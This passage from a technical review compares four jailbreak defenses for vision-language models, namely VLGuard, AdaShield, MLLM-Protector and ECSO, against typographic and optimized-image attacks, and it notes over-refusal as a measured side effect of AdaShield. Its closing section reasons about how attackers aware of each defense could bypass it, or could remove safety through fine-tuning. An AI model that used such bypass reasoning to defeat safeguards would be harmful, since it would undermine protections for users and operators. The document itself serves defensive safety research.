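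Ding, Li and Zhang (2024), a competing team, found ECSO less effective on FigStep. In *ETA*, they measured unsafe answers with a separate safety classifier, and ECSO reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate from 58.6% to 37.4%. On MM-SafetyBench's SD+OCR images, the rate fell from 40.5% to 15.9%, much closer to what Gou and colleagues reported. Ding and colleagues blame ECSO's self-check, which they consider too inaccurate. Results from the 13B model are partly consistent with this explanation, since its rate on FigStep fell from 61.6% to 15.0%, and a larger model may well be better at judging its own answers.

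### False alarms and lost detail

On three benchmarks of ordinary questions (MME, MMBench and MM-Vet), the five models wrongly flagged between 0 and 4.6% of their own answers, with the highest rate from Qwen-VL-Chat on MM-Vet. LLaVA flagged 0.5% on MM-Vet and 1.2% on MMBench, and its scores changed little, from 30.5 to 30.6 on MM-Vet and from 64.6 to 64.2 on MMBench. These benchmarks ask about subjects such as objects, colors and arithmetic, so the results are weak evidence of how ECSO handles harmless questions on sensitive subjects.

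A false alarm in ECSO does not have to end in a refusal, because the model can still answer from the caption. Gou and colleagues compared this with a version that refused whenever the self-check flagged an answer. LLaVA scored 30.0 on MM-Vet with automatic refusals and 30.6 with the caption steps. The difference was small because false alarms were rare.

Ding and colleagues object that replacing an image with text can lose critical visual information. This can't matter much on ordinary benchmarks, because the replacement is rare there. It matters more for borderline requests, where the self-check is more likely to trigger the replacement and a useful answer may depend on a detail the caption omits. On a test of helpfulness, GPT-4 rated answers from Ding and colleagues' own method as better than or equal to ECSO's 80.8% of the time. Their method keeps the image throughout, but it also chooses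 among several candidate sentences, so the result does not isolate the effect of the captions.

### ECSO as a source of training data

ECSO's safe answers can also serve as training examples. Gou and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5-7B with ECSO on VLGuard's training requests, without using the dataset's own refusals. They kept the 232 requests for which the self-check had flagged the first answer and paired each with ECSO's new answer. Training on these alone damaged the model's ordinary abilities, so they added 150 examples in which LLaVA had judged its first answer harmless.

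For comparison, they trained a second model on 232 of VLGuard's own examples and 200 of LLaVA's unflagged answers. On the eight scenarios with SD+OCR images, the harmless rate was 81.4% for the model trained on ECSO's answers and 73.7% for the one trained on VLGuard's. The first model also kept its MME score, while the second model's score fell. Gou and colleagues suggest that answers written by LLaVA itself conflict less with the rest of its training than answers written by GPT-4.

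The second model was trained on less than a tenth of the roughly 3,000 VLGuard pairs, so the comparison does not show that ECSO's data would beat VLGuard as its developers used it. When Gou and colleagues reproduced the post-hoc recipe with the full set, they reported only its effect on ordinary ability, a fall in the combined MME score from 1,726.9 to 1,632.0. Ding and colleagues also measured a loss on MME after post-hoc training, so the recipe seems to reduce ordinary ability more than the benchmarks in the VLGuard paper suggested.

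Neither trained model was as safe as the original LLaVA with ECSO (86.4%). Adding ECSO to the trained models brought them to 90.1% and 89.2%, so combining training with ECSO was safer than using either alone.

### Separate judges or a self-check

| | MLLM-Protector | ECSO |
|---|---|---|
| Extra models | A 3B detector and a 7B detoxifier | None |
| Extra work on every answer | One pass through the detector | One self-check by the main model |
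| Extra work on flagged answers | One rewrite | A caption and a new answer |
| What the judge receives | The answer | The image, the typed text and the answer |
| What the replacement draws on | The typed text and the harmful answer | The typed text and a caption |

The published results allow a rough comparison on the six scenarios that Pi and colleagues used. With SD+OCR images, 13.1% of LLaVA's answers were harmful under MLLM-Protector and about 15% under ECSO. With OCR images, the figures were 6.7% and about 11%. ECSO did better on pornography with SD+OCR images, where 23.8% of answers were harmful, compared with 42.2% under MLLM-Protector. ECSO came close to MLLM-Protector's results without any training, though the two teams scored their answers separately, so small differences mean little.

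MLLM-Protector needs more memory because its two extra models together have more parameters than the LLaVA-7B they protect. ECSO instead makes extra calls to the main model. Ding and colleagues found that it raised LLaVA's average time per answer on MMBench from 0.23 to 0.48 seconds. They attribute the increase to unnecessary corrections, but false alarms occurred on only about 1% of those questions, so the self-check itself is a more likely cause. MMBench answers are very short, and the relative delay should be smaller when the first answer is long.

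Both methods lose visual information when they replace an answer. ECSO keeps some of it by passing on a caption written for the question. MLLM-Protector's detoxifier has only the typed text and any details about the picture in the flagged answer, so it can't easily correct a false alarm when the right answer depends on visual detail.

ECSO also depends on the base model's own refusals. Gou and colleagues left out the five MM-SafetyBench scenarios on politics and professional advice because the models rarely abstained there even when the questions were typed. With SD+OCR images, ECSO's harmless rate in those scenarios stayed below 9% for four of the five models. (The LLaVA and ShareGPT4V figures are identical in every cell, so one set is probably a copying error.) MLLM-Protector's detoxifier instead learned to refuse from its own training data, so the system can protect a model whose base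 never learned to refuse, as long as the detector recognizes the harm.

Putting an image into words does not guarantee a refusal either. Guo and colleagues gave text-only models the typed questions from MM-SafetyBench, first alone and then with captions of the OCR images. Captions lowered the share of questions that Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse from 77.7% to 38.3%, but the share for the 70B version hardly changed (87.6% and 86.7%). Their phrase matching may have missed some refusals and counted them as failures. Guo and colleagues still preferred a text-only judge to ECSO's self-check because they considered current vision-language models too unreliable to do the checking.

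*OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tests both defenses on GPT-4o, a stronger model than either team used. One of the attacks, MML, scrambles or encrypts the harmful request and has the model decode it. Its ASR was 56.6% with no defense, 27.5% with ECSO and 0.3% with MLLM-Protector. A caption of an encrypted request may contain only the encrypted words, which would give ECSO's base model little to refuse, whereas MLLM-Protector's detector reads the finished answer. However, ECSO did slightly better on CS-DJ, which distracts the model with many small images. The ASR there was 13.2% with ECSO, 14.9% with MLLM-Protector and 23.0% with no defense.

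## How the four defenses fare against typographic and optimized attacks

Each defense's developers tested it on harmful images with readable text. Images optimized to break the defended model are a harder test, and only VLGuard appears to have been tested on them. The table shows who tested each combination of defense and attack, and its second column includes a result from each defense's original paper. "None found" does not necessarily mean untested, because other papers may contain a test.

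| Defense | Typographic attack | Image optimized without regard to the defense | Image optimized against the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard | Its authors (FigStep ASR from 90.4% to 0%) and others | Others | Its authors |
| AdaShield | Its authors (FigStep ASR from 70.5% to 10.5%) and others | Others, but only combined with visible harmful content | None found |
| MLLM-Protector | Its authors (FigStep ASR from 79.3% to 6.3%) and others | Others | None found |
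| ECSO | Its authors (harmful answers to OCR images from 51.9% to 9.7%) and others | Others | None found |

### VLGuard under white-box attack

Zong and colleagues used Qi and colleagues' method, with a budget of 16/255, to attack three versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B: the original and the two fine-tuned on VLGuard. The attack had access to the fine-tuned weights, so it could search for the image that best undid the safety training. Detoxify, a classifier for insults, threats, obscenity and similar language, scored the outputs. The table gives the share of outputs it flagged in at least one category.

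| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Ordinary image | Optimized image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.0% | 49.1% |
| Mixed fine-tuning | 19.3% | 41.5% |
| Post-hoc fine-tuning | 15.2% | 37.9% |

With an ordinary image, the post-hoc model's toxicity rate was 23.8 points lower than the original model's, and the mixed model's was 19.7 points lower. Under attack, these gaps shrank to 11.2 and 7.6 points, because the attack added about 10 points to the original model's rate and more than 22 to each tuned model's. The attacked post-hoc model was almost as toxic as the original model with an ordinary image, and the attacked mixed model was slightly more toxic than the original model with an ordinary image.

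Zong and colleagues stress that the tuned models were still safer than the original under the same attack. However, 16/255 was the smallest budget Qi and colleagues used, and a larger one might have closed more of the gap. The test also measures toxic language rather than compliance with harmful requests. In Qi and colleagues' version, models continue provocative text, whereas VLGuard teaches them to refuse requests. This may be why the post-hoc model's rate was as high as 15.2% even without an attack. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. In two of the six rows, the share flagged for toxicity is higher than the share flagged on any count, but the difference is at most two points, too small to change the conclusion.

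VLGuard did better against Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a text attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request and drops the least promising versions. The attack succeeded 62% of the time against the original LLaVA, 34% against the post-hoc model and 20% against the mixed model. The average number of queries rose from 16.0 to about 21 for both tuned models. Zong and colleagues limited the search to a depth of three to save computing time, so a longer search might succeed more often. All three rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests a test of about 50 requests. If so, the two tuned models differ by only about seven requests.

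### Why VLGuard scored zero in MMJ-Bench

Weng and colleagues got much better results for VLGuard. They tested it on four models with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and judged the responses with the HarmBench classifier. On LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6, VLGuard reduced the ASR of every attack to zero, including those with optimized images. It helped much less on Qwen-VL. ImgJP, in the last row, is another method for optimizing an image.

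| Input | LLaVA-1.5, no defense | LLaVA-1.5, VLGuard | Qwen-VL, no defense | Qwen-VL, VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | 59.0% | – | 4.5% | – |
| FigStep | 50.5% | 0% | 42.0% | 33.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench, SD+OCR | 27.0% | 0% | 27.0% | 25.0% |
| Qi and colleagues' method, 16/255 | 58.5% | 0% | 13.0% | 8.5% |
| Qi and colleagues' method, no limit | 48.5% | 0% | 9.0% | 6.0% |
| ImgJP | 57.0% | 0% | 11.0% | 6.0% |

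The zeros are consistent with the white-box result because the optimized images had almost no effect on LLaVA-1.5. For Qi and colleagues' attack, Weng and colleagues optimized the images on MiniGPT-4 and transferred them to LLaVA-1.5. On the undefended model, the 16/255 image did no better than a blank one (58.5% against 59.0%). AttackVLM, which repeatedly queries the target model to estimate how to change the pixels, was the only optimized attack to beat the blank image, by just 3.5 points. These attacks leave the harmful request in the typed text, so VLGuard only had to make the model refuse a written request, with little interference from the images.

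InstructBLIP would have been a more revealing test, because the transferred image was clearly more effective than a blank one on that model. But it has no official fine-tuning scripts, and Weng and colleagues left it out of the VLGuard experiment.

The weak results on Qwen-VL are a separate problem because they include ordinary typographic attacks. Weng and colleagues don't explain them. They trained each model on VLGuard for one epoch, which was enough for both LLaVA models, although Zong and colleagues used three for LLaVA. VLGuard's success on LLaVA evidently doesn't guarantee success on a model with different components and training.

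AdaShield-A did better on typographic attacks. Across all six models, it reduced the average ASR from 25.1% to 0.9% on FigStep and from 22.2% to 2.0% on MM-SafetyBench. Weng and colleagues didn't test it on purely optimized attacks, because it was designed for harmful content that is visible in the image. The closest test was Hades, which combines readable text, a generated picture and an optimized perturbation. AdaShield-A reduced the average ASR of Hades from 26.4% to 2.8%, but the model could still find harmful content in the text and picture, so this is weak evidence of how it would handle an image whose only harmful feature is the perturbation. AdaShield-S, which uses a fixed prompt, was less reliable and raised the ASR of Hades on Qwen-VL from 11% to 16%.

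Weng and colleagues describe AdaShield-A's effect on usefulness as "minimal to positive", but in their results it cut LLaVA-1.5's MM-Vet score by half, from 30.6 to 15.2. Four of the other five models scored higher with AdaShield-A, and the fifth, MiniGPT-4-7B, lost 2.4 points. VLGuard left LLaVA-1.5's score almost unchanged, at 30.7.

### AdaShield's uneven results across models

Later papers on new defenses often use these four methods as baselines. *DAVSP* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AdaShield on several models. Its own method puts a trained border around the image and adds AdaShield-S's prompt to the text. DeepSeek-V3 judged whether the models resisted each harmful request, and the table shows the share of FigStep requests they failed to resist.

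| Model | No defense | AdaShield-S | AdaShield-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 55.2% | 0.6% | – |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 57.0% | 55.8% | 36.6% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 42.0% | 32.6% | – |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 26.4% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

The same fixed prompt almost eliminated successful FigStep attacks on the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 but had almost no effect on the 13B version. In tests by Weng and colleagues, which also used the 7B version, AdaShield-A halved the MM-Vet score. The warning probably makes the 7B model refuse many requests, whether or not they are harmful. A very low ASR on that model is therefore weak evidence that the prompt helps it recognize harm.

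The *DAVSP* experiments also found performance losses that did not show up on MM-Vet. With AdaShield-A, LLaVA-1.5-13B's MM-Vet score barely changed (39.2 to 38.6), in line with the original AdaShield results. But its score on MME fell from 1,818 to 1,606, and its score on LLaVA-Bench, a set of open-ended questions about images, fell from 69.8 to 61.2. AdaShield-S caused similar losses. AdaShield-A is supposed to leave ordinary questions unchanged, so it was probably adding its warning to many of them in these tests.

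In *MMALIGNER*, a different team, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), tested AdaShield on an unfamiliar kind of attack. They built its prompt collection from 50 FigStep images, then tried it on images accompanied by text-based jailbreak templates, using the safety classifier Llama Guard Vision to judge the answers. On LLaVA-NeXT, AdaShield raised the harmless rate from 41.8% to only 45.2%, while MLLM-Protector raised it to 97.2%. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the rate rose from 36.7% to 75.1% with AdaShield and 95.6% with MLLM-Protector. AdaShield did much better on FigStep itself, with harmless rates of at least 95% on all four models, although the percentages suggest this test had only 22 prompts. These results fit the earlier concern that AdaShield-A depends on new attacks resembling the stored ones.

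The *MMALIGNER* comparison also includes a baseline that follows VLGuard's fine-tuning method. It was trained on 200 samples from MM-SafetyBench instead of VLGuard's own data, so its poor results on FigStep aren't evidence against VLGuard.

### ECSO and MLLM-Protector against optimized images

In *Q-MLLM* (NDSS 2026), Zhao, Li and colleagues compared ECSO and MLLM-Protector against typographic and optimized attacks on LLaVA-1.5, with GPT-4o judging the answers. For the optimized attacks, they used 520 requests with ImgJP and 40 with Qi and colleagues' method. The table converts their defense success rates into ASRs.

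| Attack | No defense | ECSO | MLLM-Protector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP, 8/255 | 41.5% | 12.7% | 2.9% |
| ImgJP, 16/255 | 45.6% | 12.7% | 4.7% |
| ImgJP, no limit | 73.8% | 13.1% | 6.7% |
| Qi and colleagues' method, no limit | 50.0% | 30.0% | 12.5% |
| FigStep | 57.0% | 37.4% | 6.3% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 35.2% | 16.2% | 16.6% |

Unlike the transferred images in MMJ-Bench, the optimized images had a clear effect here. Raising the ImgJP budget from 8/255 to unlimited increased the undefended model's ASR by 32 points, but increased it by only 0.4 points with ECSO. This would make sense if the self-check catches most harmful answers, because ECSO then discards the image, however strong the attack. ECSO was less effective against Qi and colleagues' attack, although the 30% figure represents 12 of only 40 requests.

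The share of successful attacks that a defense blocks is easier to compare across rows:

$$\text{share blocked} = 1 - \frac{\text{ASR with defense}}{\text{ASR without defense}}$$

For MLLM-Protector, the share stays between 90% and 93% at all three ImgJP budgets, which makes sense because its detector reads only the answer. The share is lower than the detector's near-perfect score on harmful answers in Pi and colleagues' test. Some of the difference may come from the detoxifier failing to remove the harm, or from GPT-4o applying a stricter standard.

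Zhao and colleagues do not say that they recomputed the images with either defense in place. If they optimized the images on LLaVA alone, the results cover an attacker who has the model's weights but doesn't know about the defenses. Zhao and colleagues may also have copied the two FigStep figures from earlier papers, since ECSO's 37.4% is identical to Ding and colleagues' published result and MLLM-Protector's 6.3% is identical to Pi and colleagues'. If so, these figures add no new evidence on typographic attacks.

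Zhang and colleagues separately tested ECSO in their *DAVSP* experiments. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, it reduced FigStep's ASR from 57.0% to 19.2%, close to what Ding and colleagues measured on the same model, while AdaShield-A reduced it to 36.6%. Combining ECSO with the trained border and AdaShield-S's prompt reduced the ASR to 5.8%, so protecting the input and checking the answer can complement each other.

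The *MMALIGNER* results for ECSO are very different and probably reflect a faulty reproduction. On MM-SafetyBench, ECSO appeared to lower Llama 3.2 Vision's harmless rate from 90.0% to 46.4%. ECSO keeps every answer that passes the self-check, so a fall this large would require it to flag many harmless answers and replace them with harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues also changed the method. Their self-check prompt contained only the answer, and their caption prompt asked for a general description of the image instead of one tailored to the user's question. They used the released models for MLLM-Protector, which reached harmless rates of 96% to 99% in the same test.

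### Attackers who know about the defense

For AdaShield, ECSO and MLLM-Protector, the effect of an image optimized against the defense itself has to be inferred from how each method works.

AdaShield looks the most vulnerable. Its warning is ordinary text in the model's input, so an attacker who knows the wording can search for an image that overrides it. White-box search undid much of the safety VLGuard had gained from retraining the weights, and there is no obvious reason a prompt would hold up better. AdaShield-A might not even add its warning, because its stored requests come from attacks that put the harmful content in the image, and a typed harmful request paired with an ordinary-looking photograph may not be similar enough to any of them.

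One small experiment in the *DAVSP* paper comes close to testing AdaShield-S against optimized attacks. Zhang and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5-13B with optimized versions of 100 MM-SafetyBench inputs. The attack success rate was 7% with their full method and 19% when they replaced the trained border with random pixels, apparently keeping AdaShield-S's prompt. Without a result for the undefended model, it is impossible to tell how much the prompt helped.

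ECSO gives the model the image in every step except the last. The simplest successful attack would need one image that both produces a harmful answer and makes the model judge that answer harmless. This is harder than producing the answer alone, but a single image could plausibly do both, because the same model performs both tasks and Qi and colleagues' universal images weakened refusals across many different requests. Leaving the image out of the self-check would remove the attacker's direct influence on the judgment, and Gou and colleagues found the check about as accurate without the image. The caption would remain a possible weak point, because the model writes it with the image as input.

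MLLM-Protector should be the hardest of the three to defeat by changing pixels. The image can affect the detector only through the text of the answer, so the attacker needs a harmful answer that the detector scores as harmless. Finding one is difficult because the answer is made of discrete tokens, so small pixel changes don't change the detector's score smoothly. An attacker who can try many times may still succeed, because the detector makes mistakes and a single one is enough.

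All of this assumes that the attacker cannot remove the defense. Zhang and colleagues point out in the *MMALIGNER* paper that anyone who has an open model's weights can run it without external safeguards. AdaShield, ECSO and MLLM-Protector can therefore protect only a service whose operator controls the whole system, though they can do so even if the attacker knows the underlying model's weights. VLGuard's protection is part of the weights and stays with a downloaded copy, but further training can weaken it. Zhang and colleagues tested models trained with VLGuard's recipe on the team's own 200 samples. After fine-tuning on 1,000 ordinary LLaVA instructions, with no harmful examples added on purpose, the models' average refusal rate on MM-SafetyBench fell from 67.3% to 44.3%.
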